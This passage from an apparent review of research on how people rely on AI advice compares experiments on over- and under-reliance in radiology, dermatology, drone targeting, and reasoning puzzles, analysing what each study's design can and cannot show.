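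This *overfitting* can make the benchmark far too high. In the example with the confidence display, one of the two answers is right in every case, so an overfitted benchmark would be 100 when the true one is 70. The person who scored 60 would appear to have lost 40 points instead of 10. An overfitted benchmark also measures people against answers that nobody could have known beforehand, which the framework was meant to avoid.

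Guo et al. (2024) used this overfitted estimate for their main results and present it as an upper bound. They also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar signals and finding the best choice for each group. This lowers the benchmark because the imaginary decision-maker can no longer use differences within a group. Groups that are too small bring back the overfitting, so they tested the results on held-out data. The main conclusions held in all three experiments, including the finding that poor discrimination was the main source of loss on the LSAT. That finding is therefore more secure than any estimate of how much better people could have done.

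The rational decision-maker is also restricted to choosing between the person's first answer and the AI's. An LSAT question has four options, and a participant who disagrees with the AI might reconsider and choose a third answer. She might also notice a mistake that she and the AI both made. In either case she could get a question right that the benchmark gets wrong, so the benchmark is an upper limit on performance only for people who stick to their first answer or the AI's.

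The restriction also affects what explanations can do. In the framework, an explanation can't raise the benchmark, because everything in it comes from the case and the AI's answer, which the rational decision-maker already has. This would be true of someone who could reason without limit. But a student who reads a good argument about an LSAT question may find an answer she could never have worked out alone, even if she learns nothing from it about the AI's reliability.

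The two losses also don't measure a person's own skill. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. With its help, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. Neither has misused the AI, so the framework assigns no loss to either, but an employer would care a great deal about the difference. Better training for Blake would raise the benchmark.

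Finally, the framework assumes that each person formed her own view and looked at the AI's. Asking for a first answer affects her later behaviour, and it doesn't guarantee that either assumption holds. If she types an arbitrary answer just to see the AI's advice, she will look less able than she is and the AI will look more useful.

### Measuring information instead of choices

Later work drops the restriction to two answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of an AI's output as how much it would reduce a person's expected losses if she used it optimally. People may benefit less than this because they misread the output or give it the wrong weight. The definition also explains why a higher score on a standard test, which measures the AI's knowledge, may not make it a better assistant. The person benefits from what the AI adds to her own knowledge.

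Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offer a way to estimate this added value:

Added value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

Here D is the set of decisions people already make, V is further information, such as an AI's predictions, and R is the best expected score a rational person could achieve using the information in the brackets. She can combine that information in any way, so the method works for prices and probabilities as well as for yes-or-no answers.

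In their experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of these as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Both were off by a little over 14% on average. The researchers estimated that the first AI could improve people's own guesses by 2.6 percentage points more than the second could.

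People got little of this advantage. The first AI reduced their average error by 6.24 points and the second by 5.96. The difference grew to 1.6 points when the screen highlighted the facts that had given the AI information people lacked. People using the first AI reduced their error by 6.94 points with these highlights and by 5.88 with an ordinary explanation. Guo and colleagues built the task so that the AI had something to add, and they describe it as a proof of concept. It suggests that an explanation can help people use an AI better if it draws their attention to what they don't know.

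They also analysed an existing study in which more than 5,000 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgments about 15%. The judgments people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone.

Berger and colleagues try to avoid this waste by combining independent human and AI answers instead of asking people to weigh the advice. They test methods for doing this on data from both the Bansal and the Lai and Tan experiments, and report that combining the answers raises accuracy. These methods also don't require people to rely on AI rationally, though someone must still decide how much weight each answer deserves.

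Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model that weighting directly. They express the evidence on each side as log-odds, which are positive if it favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". The person decides by the sign of

*w*ₕ × (her own evidence) + *w*ₐ × (the AI's evidence)

Suppose a decision-maker's own evidence makes "yes" three times as likely as "no", while the AI's makes "no" nine times as likely as "yes". If her evidence and the AI's are independent, she should give both a weight of 1. Together they make "no" three times as likely as "yes", so she should switch to "no". If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.285, it favors "no" by about 1.9 to 1, which is less than the 3 to 1 for "yes", and she keeps her answer.

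Kong and colleagues estimated that weight for 315 crowd workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The workers gave the AI's evidence between a quarter and a third of the weight a rational person would have. In this model, giving the AI too little weight corresponds to reliance loss.

A person and an AI often draw on the same evidence, such as the same shadow on a scan. If the person treats the AI's opinion as entirely new, she counts the shadow twice, an error that is a counterpart to discrimination loss. Kong and colleagues show that someone who double-counts in this way can sometimes do better by giving the AI's opinion too little weight, because the two errors partly cancel. Correcting her trust in the AI could therefore make her less accurate if she still doesn't notice the overlap.

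The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and GPT-4o's, using the worker's stated confidence and GPT-4o's accuracy on each question. Workers had followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements and were right 85.1% of the time. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and was right 87.7% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 88.4%. Part of that gain depended on knowing GPT-4o's accuracy on each question, which the researchers had measured by running it up to 50 times and the workers didn't know.

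With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. By the rule's standard, some of the workers' choices were errors of reliance, but the workers were using evidence the researchers had not recorded.

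## Whether people follow AI too much or too little

The crowd workers in Kong and colleagues' study gave the AI's evidence too little weight, but most warnings about AI assistance are about people giving it too much. Experiments with doctors support both views. These experiments differ in how often the advice was wrong and in whether anyone measured how well the AI does alone. In at least one of them, the same doctors made both mistakes.

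### Evidence for too much

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which wrong advice badly misled specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had chosen the grades. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

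| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions clearly did harm at every level of experience, but it is less clear that the radiologists followed suggestions too often. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how anyone would have done unaided. At these rates, the inexperienced readers, whom wrong suggestions misled most, would have graded about 62% of the 40 test images correctly, while copying every suggestion would have given them 70%. They departed from about a fifth of the right suggestions, and lost more correct grades that way than they gained by correcting wrong ones.

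Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study that did include an unaided reading. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they caught a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Levy and colleagues' clinicians likewise overlooked terms that their software had left out. The mammogram researchers had deliberately filled their test set with AI errors, so the study can't show whether the prompts helped or harmed overall.

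Experience seems to protect some readers completely from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when it falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. With so few readers, this is weak evidence against the mammography result, where even the most experienced group did worse.

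Doctors may be susceptible to advice whoever gives it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Of the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of the cases with wrong advice and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

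The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not affect their accuracy. Gaube and colleagues call the overall pattern over-reliance. But their study had no group without advice, and some of the X-rays were so hard that doctors often misread them even with good advice, so some of the misdiagnoses would probably have happened anyway.

Using deliberately worthless advice avoids part of this problem, because any reliance on it is too much. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used such advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants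 then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and never told them whether they had been right.

In the first experiment, 135 people changed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy was 72.1% initially and 53.8% after a disagreement in the first experiment, and 65.0% and 41.3% in the second. Whether the robot had a body, or looked and talked like a person, made little difference.

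This is better evidence of over-trust than most experiments offer, because Holbrook and colleagues asked people what they believed. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Their only basis for rating the robot was its statement that it could process images but might be wrong.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realized the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. That inference works only for someone who knows she is usually right. If she thinks she is guessing, she would expect even a perfect robot to disagree with her half the time. Participants' initial confidence averaged only about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, so many of them may have had no way to detect the fault.

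In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, wrong advice from AI lowered doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores even though they had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm, because every doctor had taken it, or whether the flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked without access to recommendations.

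### Evidence for too little

Research on *algorithm aversion* suggests that people sometimes follow algorithms too little. According to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) documented that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even algorithms that demonstrably outperform human judgment. Logg and colleagues (2019) found conditions that produce the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes as following identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

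Neither finding by itself shows how much people should have relied on the algorithm. Preferring an algorithm to a person is sensible if the algorithm is better, and abandoning an algorithm after a few mistakes is unreasonable only if the user had enough evidence that it was still the better choice.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much weight experts give to an AI. They paid 227 professional radiologists to estimate, from chest X-rays, the probability that each patient had certain conditions. The radiologists worked with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five specialists as the correct answer, and by that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

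Seeing the AI's probabilities moved radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them significantly more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did, which suggests that radiologists know useful things that the AI doesn't. They weighted the AI's evidence at 0.26 and their own evidence at 0.88, whereas a rational person would weight each at 1. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, the reverse of automation bias.

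Giving the AI too little weight cannot fully explain the radiologists' results. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only error is to underweight the AI's prediction never does worse for seeing it, because she adjusts her judgment in the right direction but not far enough. Yet when the prediction was uncertain, the radiologists did worse with it than without it. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

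Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, she will raise her estimate if she treats it as new evidence. If she gives the AI a weight of 0.26, her estimate rises to about 59%. But the AI has looked at the same shadow. If it would normally give a higher figure for a real case that looks like this one, its 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. In that case, the AI's figure has misled her even though she gave it too little weight.

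A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight on average and still make some judgments worse by using it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it would be best to send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer.

Trials with language models have repeatedly found doctors scoring below the model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to Sánchez, the explanations offered in the paper include poor prompting and doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression,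 but nobody tested these. Doctors who prompted GPT-4 poorly may never have received a correct answer to reject.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials have found better results when doctors work with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether the AI's opinion came before or after the doctor's. Doctors with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either trial.

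In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American generalists write management plans for cases that other doctors had sent to specialists, and graded the plans against specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions. Doctors wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 made many appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. If the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations from the chats, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and those recommendations alone.

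This is strong evidence of under-use, though the grading may exaggerate its extent. The automatic grader often marked an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions were counselling and follow-up, which the doctors may have considered somebody else's job. Some doctors hardly used the AI at all, and the average conversation had fewer than two exchanges.

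The average shortfall in *AutoAnalysis* is consistent with this. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar shortfall in 2024, of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* used almost entirely different experiments, all of them on generative AI. However, its estimate of the shortfall comes from only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone.

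The shortfall has not gone away as AI has improved. However, it does not directly measure reliance, because the experiments include creative work, where people do more than accept or reject an answer. Pairs in which the person and the AI divided the work did better, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not be the cause.

### Both mistakes in one experiment

A team that scores below its AI has usually rejected too much right advice. It may also have accepted wrong advice that it could have caught. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to count both. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They could then change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a system in which a language model looks up medical texts and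 cites them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right on 87.5% of these decisions.

| | Only CORA right at first | Only the physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right in the end | 110 | 31 |
| Physician wrong in the end | 61 | 17 |
| Total | 171 | 48 |

If the physicians had copied CORA every time, they would have gained the 61 right answers they missed and lost the 31 they rightly kept, for a net gain of 30. By that comparison, they followed CORA too little. The rest of the gap comes from six right answers that physicians changed to wrong ones even though CORA had agreed with them. But they also gave up 17 right answers for wrong advice. If they had kept those 17 and changed nothing else, their accuracy would have risen by another 2.3 points.

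The two losses come from different questions, so fixing one need not worsen the other. But a general warning to be more sceptical would probably lower the score and increase under-reliance. The physicians accepted 110 right answers and 17 wrong ones. If a warning had made them reject a random tenth of these, they would have lost 11 right answers and avoided about two wrong ones.

The physicians followed CORA more often when they thought at least one citation supported its answer. In those cases they adopted right advice 76.9% of the time but resisted wrong advice only 34.8% of the time. When they thought no citation supported the answer, they adopted right advice 34.0% of the time and resisted wrong advice 92.0% of the time. Chanda and colleagues treat apparent support for a wrong answer as the main safety risk.

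The same counts show that scepticism also led to mistakes. Where physicians saw no support and only one side was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. Someone who knew this and had no other clue should have followed CORA even in these cases. The physicians had other clues, such as how sure they were of their own answers, so there may have been a better policy than always following CORA, but they did worse than that by keeping their own answer almost every time.

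### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Wrong advice | More accurate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, planted | Not measured |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8, planted | Not measured |
| Holbrook and colleagues | About half, at random | People |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The AI's own errors | The AI, for most radiologists |
| Goh and colleagues | The AI's own errors | The AI |
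| Wu and colleagues | The AI's own errors | The AI |
| Chanda and colleagues | The AI's own errors, about 1 in 8 | The AI |

Researchers who report too much reliance have mostly planted errors in the AI's advice and counted how many of those errors people accept, while those who report too little have mostly let a strong AI make its own mistakes and compared people using it with the AI alone. The share of wrong advice can change the conclusion from one to the other even if people behave identically. If Dratsch and colleagues had made only 5% of the suggestions wrong, and the inexperienced readers had responded to right and wrong ones exactly as they did, the readers would have scored about 77%. That is 18 points below the suggestions' 95% accuracy, so the experiment would have looked like under-reliance.

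Real screening is closer to that second case. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or standard reading by two radiologists. Reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and took 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial did not measure how often readers accepted a wrong prompt. Those readers may have been as susceptible as the radiologists in the experiment, but if so, the AI's correct prompts more than made up for it.

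How much people should defer to an AI depends as much on their skill relative to the AI as on the error rate. The less specialised doctors in the chest X-ray experiment resisted wrong advice less often than the radiologists, but they also had less knowledge to judge it with, so more deference may have been right for them. An average can hide such differences. About a fifth of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study were more accurate than the AI and would have become less accurate by copying it, while the rest would have become more accurate.

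What people learn about an AI's accuracy can lead them to follow it too much or too little. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row and then a run in which 30% were wrong, so the early record made the product look better than it was. Holbrook and colleagues' participants learned nothing about the robot's record. By contrast, participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research avoided good algorithms after seeing them err. Feedback can show people that an AI is inaccurate, but a few visible mistakes can also make them distrust a good one. Telling people the AI's accuracy might help. It did in Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, though the participants who were told still scored well below the AI.

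High stakes are a less convincing explanation. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) compares Dietvorst and colleagues' work on decisions such as university admissions with Logg and colleagues' work on tasks such as predicting popular songs. It infers that people avoid algorithms when a bad decision could do harm. But the two sets of experiments also differed in whether people had seen the algorithm fail. And the drone participants, who were imagining the deaths of children, still changed their answers most of the time. Stakes did affect the direction of their mistakes, since they were less willing to switch from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally".

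The kind of task may matter more. According to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, Castelo and colleagues (2019) found more aversion to algorithms on subjective tasks. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical advice in military decisions, participants often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none reported following the robot blindly. But these comments may not reflect how participants acted, since the radiologists who thought less of AI advice were no better at resisting it.

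Few studies have looked for reliance in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, compared clinical notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers consider compelling evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's content. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored good suggestions.

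## Why people accept wrong advice: unchecked answers and persuasive reasons

Some people accept a wrong answer because they never checked it, and others because they read the AI's reasons and found them convincing. Over-trust can lead to either mistake, but it isn't the only cause. A doctor may skip a check because she knows exactly how often the software errs and has better uses for her time, while another who finds the software's argument convincing may have no opinion of the software itself.

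### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time, so it pays only if it saves more than it costs:

Check if: chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through wastes 30 minutes. Checking saves time overall if the AI is wrong more often than 2 ÷ (0.8 × 30), or 8.3% of the time. Checking 100 answers takes 200 minutes, and it prevents 120 minutes of wasted time if the error rate is 5%, or 360 minutes if it is 15%.

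If an error wastes ten hours instead, checking saves time at any error rate above about 0.4%. Checks can also introduce mistakes. If each mistake wastes 30 minutes, someone who wrongly changes 5% of the right answers she checks should check only when the error rate is above 13.7%.

Over-trust affects this calculation only by making people underestimate the chance that the answer is wrong. A clerk over-trusts the software if she doesn't check its answers because she believes its error rate is 3%, when her records show 15%. If she knows the rate is 15% but skips the check because she is tired, her mistake isn't over-trust. If the rate really is 5%, she is right not to check, even though she will accept every error the software makes. Her interests may also differ from her customers'. If an error takes five minutes of her time and 30 of the customer's, checking saves her time only when the software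 is wrong more than half the time.

Research on automation has a similar argument about *complacency*, an operator's failure to watch a machine closely enough. An operator watching several instruments will miss some faults however well she divides her attention, so a missed fault doesn't prove she was complacent. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that she is complacent only if she checks less often than would be optimal. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, describes the same standard and points out that the optimal rate is very hard to define. Moray and Inagaki also objected, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be poor system design.

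*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to define complacency in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, unlike the rule above, the best checking schedule did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with consistently reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others, but they improved over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment.

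### Making checks cheaper or more rewarding

If people skip checks to save effort, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking becomes easier or when accuracy pays more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants looked for which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could catch the error by following it.

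On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it made people accept them less often. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but following a line through it is fairly quick. The benefit was smaller when the explanation was harder to check, as with a written list of directions ("left, up, right").

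Explanations may have seemed useless in earlier work because they saved readers little effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an argument about a passage takes about as much effort as answering the question from the passage. A reader given such an explanation may as well accept the answer or work it out herself.

In another of the studies, with 114 people, a larger reward for right answers made participants less likely to accept the AI's wrong ones. The reward gave them no new information about the AI's accuracy, so it probably didn't work by correcting over-trust. Some had apparently been accepting answers to save effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a strategic choice, but the studies show only that people check more when checking takes less effort or the reward is larger; they may still check too little.

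*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think about an AI's advice without paying them to. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had a *cognitive forcing* design, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

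| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Participants' average trust in the AI was 3.72 out of 5 with forcing and 3.91 without, not a significant difference. This suggests much of the improvement came from thinking more about the pictures rather than trusting the AI less. But even with forcing, the share of people who chose correctly recovered less than halfway to the 49% seen without AI. Participants may still not have thought very hard, since a 30-second wait doesn't make anyone study a picture, or the AI's answer may have swayed them even when they did.

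Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy in those cases, roughly calculated from the averages, was about 72% without forcing and 67% with it. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss nearly cancelled the larger gain in cases where it was wrong. Both groups would have reached 75% by copying the AI every time.

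The participants also had little reason to try harder. They earned $2.50 for the whole task, and the only reward for accuracy was a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches. Most of them therefore lost no money by accepting a plausible answer without studying the picture.

### When the AI is nearly always wrong

Over-trust is hard to show when an AI is usually right, so *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used questions that its AI nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, but never saw its name.

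In the first four experiments (1a to 3 in the table), participants chose whether to see the advice. In experiment 4, it appeared automatically, as AI summaries often do in search engines. The last three experiments compared unpaid answers with answers that earned ten cents if right and lost ten cents if wrong, while declining to answer earned nothing.

| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
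|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped answering "I don't know." Without pay, people with AI were correct about a third as often as people without it, so the AI must have replaced some right answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. AI raised it from 37.7 to 73.5 with pay, and from 29.6 to 75.9 without pay.

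Participants in the unpaid groups lost nothing by guessing wrong, so answering instead of declining was not a mistake. In the paid groups, it made sense to answer only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. The paid participants in experiment 2 lost an average of about 6.4 cents per question with AI and 1.3 cents without it. Given how confident they were, those with AI probably chose to answer because they wrongly expected to make money.

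Participants in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues didn't know that the AI was unreliable, so its unreliability doesn't show, as the researchers argue, that relying on it couldn't have been sensible delegation. When the researchers tried the questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. A participant who expected an AI to know the colour of a film team's uniform may have been making a fair guess from her experience of other assistants. The experiments show that participants trusted this AI more than it deserved, but not that they trusted it more than their evidence supported.

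The effect of pay is better evidence of a mistake. Pay raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments, although the advice was equally bad with and without pay. Paid participants also asked for advice less often, on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27 in experiment 3. They may have looked up some answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record. But people without AI had the same reason to do so, and pay didn't make them more accurate in experiments 3 and 4. It's more likely that some people with AI had a better answer of their own and used it only when money was at stake. Paid participants with AI were still far less willing to decline to answer than those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether the rest of AI's effect comes from trust, saved effort or the fluency of its answers.

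### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for accepting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task, such as arithmetic to a calculator. They tested 1,372 people on puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

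Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time. In the first study, with 359 people, those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when it gave the right answer and 31.5% when it gave the wrong one. They opened the chat on only about half the puzzles, but when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without AI, at 77.0% compared with 65.3%.

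The 79.8% overstates the AI's influence. Some participants would have given the AI's wrong answer anyway, because it was the one that comes to mind first, and people without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

These figures also don't measure how much people thought. Shaw and Nave count following a wrong answer as surrender, and overriding it with the right answer as offloading, so someone who read the AI's rationale carefully and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered. But a wrong answer to such a puzzle is often easy to check. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. A participant who cared about being right could have checked this in a few seconds.

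In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. On puzzles where they used the chat, they rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Unlike Buçinca and colleagues' participants, they rejected more bad advice without also rejecting more good advice. Pay encourages people to check answers, while feedback shows them that the AI makes mistakes. Because the study combined the two, we can't tell whether people had accepted wrong answers to save effort or because they trusted the AI too much.

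In the second study, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle did not make people follow wrong answers more often. They followed 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it, so lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main reason they accepted them.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which suggests that trust also contributes. But they answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so the task may have influenced their replies. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

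### What this implies for people who use an accurate AI

Most people who use AI meet wrong answers far less often than these participants did. If people behaved exactly as in Shaw and Nave's first study, having the AI would help them on average whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% alone and 95% if they copied every answer. The same behaviour would then count as under-reliance, as with Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram readers.

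People might also behave differently with a better AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had each participant hold five conversations with an AI about questions in science, logic and probability. To vary the AI's record, they had it argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never in the first four conversations. In the fifth, they measured how far participants still relied on it.

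When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no significant difference between good and bad records. The questions had two possible answers, and people working alone had answered 47% correctly on average, about the same as guessing. Most participants therefore had little chance of noticing that the AI was wrong.

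Participants also tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start and to rely on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes, so they seem to have arrived expecting it to be accurate. Participants in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave probably did too. If so, these experiments show what happens when an AI that people expect to be reliable fails without warning. They provide little evidence about whether that expectation was too high for the assistants people normally use.

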